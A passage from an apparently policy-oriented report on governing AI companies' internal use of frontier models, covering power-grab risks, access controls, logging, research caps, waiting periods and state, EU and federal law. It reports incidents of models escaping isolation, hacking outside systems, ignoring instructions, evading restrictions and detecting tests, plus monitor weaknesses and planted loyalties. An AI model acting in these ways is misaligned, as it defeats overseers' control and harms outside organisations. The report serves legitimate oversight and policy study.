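AI agents also do less well in everyday research than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 35% of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, the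 factors in the table are too high for everyday research, although OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly.

The calculation is also more useful for assessing some routes to power than others. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, so a lead on checkable tasks might carry over to hacking. The calculation is much less useful for judging whether a model could plan a political campaign or persuade a general to join a coup.

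### OpenAI's disclosures in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their limits and acted without permission outside the company. One happened during a test and the other during limited internal use, so outsiders were at risk whether or not the company had put the model to work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

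*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) blames inadequate procedures for such incidents, which happened before the public had access to the models. It cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments had gone wrong. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky uses out of public view.

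The public learned of the incident, which happened during internal use, at least ten weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can do grows by more than half in ten weeks. By the time outsiders learned of the problem, the company might therefore already have had a considerably better model.

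The delay also suggests that less conspicuous misconduct could be harder to detect. When a model affects another company's systems, that company may notice and report it. But when an executive asks an internal model for political advice, there is no affected company to report it, and a model that quietly distorts research may leave no obvious trace.

OpenAI's response is evidence on the other side. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to the model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, it used those failures to build new tests, began monitoring the model's work over whole tasks, and gave users more control. No law required it to withdraw the model. One employee pointed out that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though this slowed its own research.

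The episode shows that a developer under competitive pressure will sometimes give up speed for safety. It also shows the value of trying a model with a small group first, since limited use revealed faults that the tests had missed. OpenAI later reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment had risen 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. The company measured this itself, and more hours do not guarantee safer models, but the increase suggests that OpenAI did more than repair one system.

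Outsiders cannot know how often companies have found similar faults and kept a model running. OpenAI also had a strong interest in correcting a model that disobeyed it. If the model had been faithfully helping executives gain power, those same executives might have been the ones deciding whether to withdraw it.

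## Limits on internal use

OpenAI's own leaders decided to withdraw its disobedient model in 2026, and nobody outside the company could have made that decision for them. Limits on internal use would settle some of these decisions in advance or give other people a say in them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes the ability to build an AI system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. At present, companies build the systems and decide whether to stop them, while evaluators can only check them and give warnings.

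Stix and colleagues propose that companies separate the job of testing a model from the job of approving its use. A team of staff would test each highly advanced model before anyone used it for real work. A separate board would read the team's report and decide whether staff could use the model, who could use it and for what. The company could appoint independent experts to the board, or government officials could take over the role once models began to affect national security. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board may fail if others can overrule or dissolve it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

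### Tests and a written case before use

Several AI companies have safety policies with tripwires, which are test results that oblige the company to take extra precautions. Stix and colleagues would apply these policies before internal use as well as before release. The company would test whether a model schemes, meaning it pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers. Later, the company might have to assume that a scheming model had passed this test, and check whether its safeguards would still contain the model. It would explain in writing why it believed the model was safe to use.

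In February 2026, Anthropic limited internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours. It kept the model out of the tools that let Claude act on company systems and allowed only a small group to test it. Staff ran about a dozen checks at once, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused to steal them, and staff found no sign of consistent misaligned aims.

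The most worrying behaviour was discovered only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks, and that the deadline had encouraged testers to look for blatant faults. Keeping the group small had also limited the variety of situations they could try.

Rare faults take a lot of testing to find. If a model breaks a rule in one session out of 10,000, testers must examine about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. During internal use, Mythos tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses, so a small group could easily have missed it. A company therefore needs to widen access in stages and keep monitoring the model, even after it passes its first tests. A pass may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can suspect it is being tested. Anthropic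 examined Mythos's internals and found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main test suite that the model had considered whether it was being tested, though it did not always write this down.

Such tests do less to prevent a power grab, because a model that obeys an ambitious executive can pass every test for disobedience. Stix and colleagues suggest developing "coup evaluations" to measure how well a model could help with a coup and how readily it would. Nobody has yet worked out how to run them. They would also reveal little about how willing a helpful-only version is to help, because it tries to comply with every request.

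The written case may be more useful here if it names who made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before they act, who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names. An executive could still ignore a warning, but the record would show that someone had given it.

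Testing a model for a day before internal use slows a developer very little, but testing it for a month slows the developer much more, and a company that imposes this delay only on itself gives its rivals an advantage. It could also evade its own rule by describing early use as testing, or by testing one version of a model and then training it further.

### Access rules that bind executives

A company can write a policy on which employees and AI agents may use a model, and for what. In Stix and colleagues' example, security researchers with clearance have full access while sales staff have little or none. Software enforces the policy through usage limits, expiring permissions and logs that the board could review daily.

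*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls for companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. The follow-up is easy to neglect. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

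Executives are harder to restrain than agents because they can order somebody to switch the controls off. Forethought therefore recommends security that works even against the most senior insiders. A company could allow access to unguarded models only through an interface that records every request, require several people to approve access, or avoid training such models at all. It could also store a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several safe places, so that staff could tell if somebody had altered the weights.

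These limits are hard to maintain in a research company because employees often fine-tune models (train them further on new examples), and any fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Forethought suggests testing whether the protections work together by having a team try, under realistic conditions, to obtain a model without safeguards and plant a secret loyalty.

Reviewers also have to recognise a plot from the sessions they read. If they read a random 1% of sessions, they would have a 39% chance of reading at least one from a private project that used 50 sessions, and a 99% chance if it used 500. But the session they read might be an ordinary request for lobbying advice. Forethought proposes that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions and consider each user's job, since a lawyer and a chief executive might have different reasons for asking about emergency powers.

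Stix and colleagues would give fewer people access to models as the models become more capable, which protects against theft and careless use. Forethought wants employees and auditors to share AI research capabilities, so that if someone makes a model secretly loyal to them, others have the tools to detect it. Restricting access too much would give a small group the exclusive access needed for a power grab. A company could avoid this by letting many employees use a model with safeguards, while preventing anyone, including the chief executive, from altering the model or using a version without safeguards on their own.

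Logging barely delays research, but waiting for approvals can slow it. In a race, logging helps mainly by letting a company catch misbehaving agents early. It reduces race pressure only if rivals can see that the winner's executives will face the same controls.

Logs are also less useful if monitors cannot follow a model's reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change OpenAI said it had not intended. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

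### A cap on AI-run research

A government could cap the computing power a developer gives to AI agents that do AI research. This would directly constrain the loop in which models help build better models. If the cap applied to every developer, it would also reduce the pressure to race, because a company with a small lead could no longer turn it into a huge one by running more of these agents.

How much a cap would slow research depends on whether AI workers can replace the computing power used for experiments. A common formula in economics gives the speed of research as

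Y = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r),

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and r determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), and substitution is easy when it exceeds 1. In an example with invented numbers, K and L both start at 1, and a company then increases L a hundredfold while K stays the same.

| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed if a cap allows only 10 times | Reduction due to the cap |
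|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 8% |

If AI labour can easily substitute for experiments, capping it greatly slows the company. If not, the shortage of experiments has already slowed the company, and a regulator would have to cap experiments instead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution with two models. Substitution was easy in the baseline model but hard in one built around frontier experiments. A regulator choosing a cap today would therefore not know whether to restrict the computing power used for AI labour or for experiments.

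The cap would also be difficult to enforce. A company might classify its agents' work as product development, or have an employee approve the agents' plans once an hour and claim that a person was in charge. Exempting safety research would avoid slowing work that everyone wants, but companies could then mislabel other work as safety research. The cap would help protect against a power grab by limiting the labour available for planting a secret loyalty, but it would not stop executives from using the spare chips for hacking or political strategy.

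Charnock and colleagues want companies to report the share of internal computing power, which measures how much work the models do but not how much they speed up research. Benchmarks are an imperfect substitute because the relevant ones are hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too close to the maximum to show further gains.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company judged that Mythos had not crossed it, but was less confident than it had been for any earlier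 model.

Governments could at least get better at checking how chips are used. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without relying on other countries' cooperation.

### Notice and a waiting period

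Governments already require permission for some dangerous products before anyone sells them. In the United States, a company needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration to test-fly a new aircraft. Stix and colleagues want AI companies to give selected agencies a description of a model's abilities and safeguards before staff start using it. In high-stakes cases, an agency could veto that use.

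A law could require developers to wait, say, 30 days before using a new model internally. This would slow developers, but it would also remove their main reward for skipping any tests that fit within the wait. Ordinarily a company that skips a month of tests gains a month, but if it has to wait anyway, the tests add no delay. Developers might still rush the training that comes before the wait, and tests would still use staff and chips.

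The drawback is a delay for every important model. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can do grows by about 21% in 30 days. A developer would lose a month only to rivals that did not also wait. If alignment is easy and such a rival is a dictatorship, the delay could do more harm than good.

Notice helps against a power grab because it stops executives from using a powerful new model for months before any official learns that it exists. It helps most if it goes to legislators as well as the head of state, and it works only if the officials can understand what they receive before the waiting period ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build their systems and to check them. If building times kept falling and checking times did not, a fixed waiting period would eventually be too short.

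Deciding what counts as a new model may be the hardest part. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and a company could keep replacing one with the next without making a change large enough to require notice. A rule based on training computation would miss improvements from better software, and a rule based on ability would rely on the same imperfect benchmarks as a research cap.

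### Letting outsiders use the same model

A law could cap a developer's hidden lead by requiring it to give outsiders access to a model within a fixed time after staff start using it. Access, unlike a written description, lets outsiders discover abilities the company has missed or concealed. Forethought proposes giving access to different groups depending on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access | Reason |
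|---|---|---|
| Military | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Weapons would be dangerous in many hands, but control by one person could enable a coup |
| Cyber | At first, only people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor them | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Nobody can create a secret loyalty that the others cannot detect |
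| Strategy | Usually the public; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | No single group gains an overwhelming advantage |

One general-purpose model may have all four capabilities, so the scheme depends on safeguards that can block some uses and allow others. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can buy Fable, which refuses high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to another model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

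Such safeguards can fail. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's account of a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The order did not cover Anthropic's American staff, so a measure meant to keep a capability from outsiders could have left only insiders with access to it.

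For now, the outsiders with access are mostly evaluators. The four companies in METR's trial could not veto its public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions.

Access has since deepened at some companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

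Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That condition could matter greatly in an investigation of executives, since the best evidence might come from someone who refused an order. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined.

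Commercial ties may weaken other evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture its first embedded evaluator, although the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

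Sharing a model with evaluators takes little time and reveals almost nothing to rivals if the evaluators keep technical details secret. Sharing it with thousands of researchers, as Kokotajlo proposes, carries more risk of theft and copying. A developer could evade either arrangement by providing a weaker model, giving outsiders too little access to discover the model's abilities, or keeping the version without safeguards to itself.

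A deadline in months is easy to check if the company has logged when internal use began. A limit on the difference in ability would be closer to what matters, but harder to measure. If progress became twice as fast, the law would have to shorten a three-month deadline to six weeks to keep the difference in ability the same.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. They found that it could discover and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-day vulnerabilities) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic chose not to put it on general sale, although its safety policy would have allowed this. In early April it gave access to about 50 partners that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing.

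The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so the restriction gave defenders a limited head start.

This broadly follows Forethought's advice to share cyber capabilities with defenders first. It was probably the right decision for protecting against outside attackers. But for about six weeks before April, the model was available only to Anthropic and any outside testers it chose. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that the company could in theory have used the exploits itself. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders had to trust it not to.

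In April, Anthropic published what the model could do, so its lead was no longer hidden, but access was still exclusive. Hospitals and governments outside the programme knew of a tool that could break into their systems, yet they could not use it to find their own weaknesses. Anthropic decided who could join and what security they needed. The partners could use the model to protect their software, which made Anthropic's control less complete, but they were not there to check what Anthropic's executives did with it.

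Logging and outside review could have reduced this danger without Anthropic releasing the model sooner and giving attackers access to it. An evaluator could have examined every use of Mythos against systems that Anthropic did not own, including use by senior staff. A government body or several partners could have had a say in who got access.

### A duty to release internal models

A stricter law could require companies to release any model within, say, three months of first using it internally. This would prevent executives from keeping their best model to themselves, and customers would soon find many of its faults.

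For Mythos, the deadline would have fallen in late May. In early June, Anthropic reported that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. The company would have had to release a dangerous model or stop using it. If the law had allowed it to stop, the company might have waited to begin internal use until the safeguards were nearly ready. Waiting would have been safer and would also have slowed any research the model was doing.

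If the law offered no such escape, developers would have to rush to finish their safeguards. Rivals could also study each new model sooner and might close the gap, and in the race model from "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.), a leader with a smaller lead takes less care. Developers could start competing to release first. The law would be most attractive if alignment were easy and misuse by customers were easy to prevent. If alignment were hard, the law would spread faulty models more widely.

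Giving auditors, legislators and government testers access by the same deadline would provide much of the protection against a power grab without a general release. Most people would still lack access to the model, so this would do less to equalise political or economic power. A law could require wider release of strategy capabilities and allow longer restrictions on cyber and military ones.

### What a company can do alone

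A developer that observes a long test period, a waiting period or a cap on research can fall behind those that do not. A 2026 statement reproduced by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and warns that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

A company can log its executives' use of models and admit evaluators without falling far behind its rivals, though it gives up money, some privacy and some of its leaders' freedom. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with measures like these. They want each company to publish who has the power to stop a model and whether anyone has used or tested that power. They consider the number of decisions that changed after an objection more informative than the number of models stopped.

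These measures also rely on facts that companies can already record, such as names, dates and permissions. But nobody can yet reliably measure how much AI speeds up research, or prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. It would therefore be reasonable to impose strict access rules now, and to treat a passed alignment test or a research cap as a rough precaution.

An executive may be able to repeal a voluntary access rule that restrains them. Forethought notes that company policies are easier to introduce than laws, but also easier to remove.

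## What the law requires for models used internally

Executives can often repeal a voluntary access rule without telling anyone outside the company. California law has made this harder since 1 January 2026 by requiring large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. If the plan limits how the company's leaders use internal models, the company could be fined for ignoring those limits, but the law does not require the plan to include them.

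New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union's AI Act may apply to models that a company never sells. Kwon and Casper examined the laws and bills of 2025 and found three gaps in how they treat internal models. It is often unclear which internal uses a law covers. Companies assess a model at fixed times but can change it every day. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist.

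### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

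The public learns much less. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. For Claude Mythos Preview, that duty arose about six weeks after internal use began. The quarterly summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

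The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of the wording of California's law but gives more power to the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A company needs the office's approval to submit summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. It can also make rules requiring companies to report or publish more. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests the state could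 send confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met its other safety and disclosure duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or copying. The auditor must also assess how much power the developer gives the senior staff responsible for safety, so an audit could reveal that a head of safety lacks authority. The developer must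 publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI specialists may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
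|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
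| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because the developers operate across the country.

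Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws were stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Transformer reports that legislators also dropped a requirement for companies to publish their internal-use reports because the companies opposed it. New York made similar cuts to its RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections.

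Confidentiality keeps the internal-use reports from rivals, but it also keeps them from voters and most legislators.

### Whether European law covers a model that nobody sells

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties.

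The EU AI Act does not state clearly whether it covers internal models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses the Act's definitions to make the case that it does. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service" in the Union, which includes supplying it "for own use". A developer that gave staff in a Paris office a research assistant built on an unreleased model would seem to be covered.

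The Act also applies to AI that a company "places on the market", which may cover internal use as well as sales. The definition refers to use in the course of a commercial activity, and in an EU regulation on deforestation that phrase includes a trader's use of goods in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

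Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports both sides. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

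Two further exceptions might help a developer avoid the Act's requirements. One covers AI that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. A developer could claim that a model which only runs AI experiments is doing science. Kwon and Casper think this argument should fail because the work is meant to develop commercial products. Pistillo concludes that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act, but that internal use itself could fall within it unless the scientific exception applies.

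Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only internally remains unsettled. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. The argument that the Act applies seems strongest when an internal model writes code for products sold in Europe, and weakest when a few researchers in California use it for experiments. A developer might also try to avoid the Act by denying its European staff access to the model, since it is unclear what counts as use "in the Union".

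Covering internally used models would matter a great deal for automated research. Companies that sign the Code agree to check whether a model can automate AI research and development. They describe in a detailed Model Report how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including by using other AI.

### Bills and promises in Washington

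CNA reported on 16 September 2026 that there was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some older rules cover particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI.

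Senators were then considering several bills. One would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that companies were taking precautions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and a developer that did not comply could not deploy its model. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper conclude that this ban would not affect a model that stayed inside the company.

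The federal commitments with deadlines are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The auditors could still start work a year before Illinois requires outside auditors.

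A company that broke these promises would face embarrassment but no fine. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of state rules only if the federal rules require comparable independent audits.

### How the three gaps affect each law

All three state laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining the term. Since testing and use overlap in practice, it may be impossible to say when extensive use began. New York's law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

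The revenue threshold creates another gap. A developer that sells nothing may never earn $500 million in a year, and so may never have to file quarterly summaries, however capable its model becomes. Safe Superintelligence could be such a company. New York originally defined a large developer by how much computing power it used, but switched to California's revenue test in the final version. California could reconsider, since its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

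Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could instead apply when a company relies on a model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. Alternatively, a law could apply once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to verify but a cruder guide to danger.

Fixed reporting dates suit products that stay the same between releases, but internal models can change between reports. A company might assess an internal model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. By then, at the pace METR measured, models could be doing tasks nearly twice as long. The EU Code handles change better because it requires updates when a model's capabilities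 change materially, for example after the model gains new tools, though the company still decides which changes are material.

Regulators have few ways to check what companies tell them. California keeps no register of developers, while New York and Illinois will register companies but not their internal models. All three states receive summaries of risk assessments without the data behind them. In California, according to Transformer, a single AI science adviser reviews the filings, and even the governor cannot force a company to act on what they reveal. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the magazine that nothing requires a company's safety practices to meet a minimum standard.

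Outsiders will learn the most from the Illinois audits, but if a company follows a weak framework, the auditor will have to report that it complied.

Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly a general safety framework for models that stay in-house, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. But they also argue that most internal models would count as placed on the market once a company builds them into working systems. If they are right, the detailed report should be due for those models as well. The federal bill would give officials access to the weights themselves, but only if they already knew which company to ask.

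### Would OpenAI have had to report?

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns incidents that cause death or injury, or catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did not disclose any harm on that scale.

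A company must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. According to Narayan, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. OpenAI could argue that the test was meant to elicit hacking, or that escaping is different from deceiving. California could answer that the test was not meant to elicit attempts to defeat OpenAI's own controls.

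Legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, said the incident didn't appear to qualify under any of the three state laws. That reading seems more likely to be right, although a court might disagree.

The case for reporting OpenAI's other incident is stronger. A model ignored an instruction to keep its results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because the model was in ordinary internal use, OpenAI could not have relied on the exception for tests. But the company could still have denied that the model used deception or that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

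If California's law applied, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. New York would allow only 72 hours, starting in 2027. The public did not learn of the incident for at least ten weeks. But a report to California would have been confidential, and the state's annual account of incidents, which begins in January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information.

The EU Code is more likely to cover a break-in that injures nobody. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. In OpenAI's case, it would be unclear whether the Act applied at all. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, and the company could also argue that it was only testing the agents.

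### Carnegie's assessment of SB 53

The difficulty of classifying these incidents supports one of the main criticisms in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment on SB 53 a year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which stricter rules would work. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. During that year, risks that had been hypothetical became documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases.

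Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

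Their description of a government that verifies is more hopeful than Kwon and Casper's finding that SB 53 has no independent means of verification. Under California law, the state trusts the companies, but much of the system for checking them still has to be built. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. They have useful knowledge of how the system works, but also some interest in defending it. This makes their call for fuller incident reporting more persuasive, because it would place new demands on the companies and the state.

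### Accidents, outsiders and the company's own leaders

None of the three state laws mentions seizing power. Their definition of catastrophic risk requires a large number of casualties or $1 billion of damage. It also requires that the model help make a weapon such as a biological one, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

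This definition covers accidents and some misuse, but it covers power grabs poorly. A chief executive who directed an obedient model to attack an election authority's computers would be overseeing the model, so even an attack that caused a billion dollars in damage might fall outside the definition. If the model helped him win power through propaganda and blackmail, there might be no deaths or damage to count. The definition would cover help with a biological weapon no matter who asked for it.

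The laws are even weaker against a head of state. They exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, and in a constitutional crisis people may disagree about what is lawful. The New York and Illinois laws cover companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so they might not cover a government that trained its own models. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

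The EU Act is broader, because Recital 110 includes foreseeable harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A plot by a company's leaders to seize power could fit that description, if the Act applied to the internal model they were using.

A few of the states' rules could still expose misconduct by insiders. Frameworks must describe how a company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside it. This requirement should cover an employee who plants a secret loyalty in a model, but perhaps not an executive with the authority to approve the change. California and Illinois also require large developers to provide an anonymous channel for complaints. The company must share these complaints with its officers and directors each quarter, but it need not share a complaint with an officer or director accused in it.

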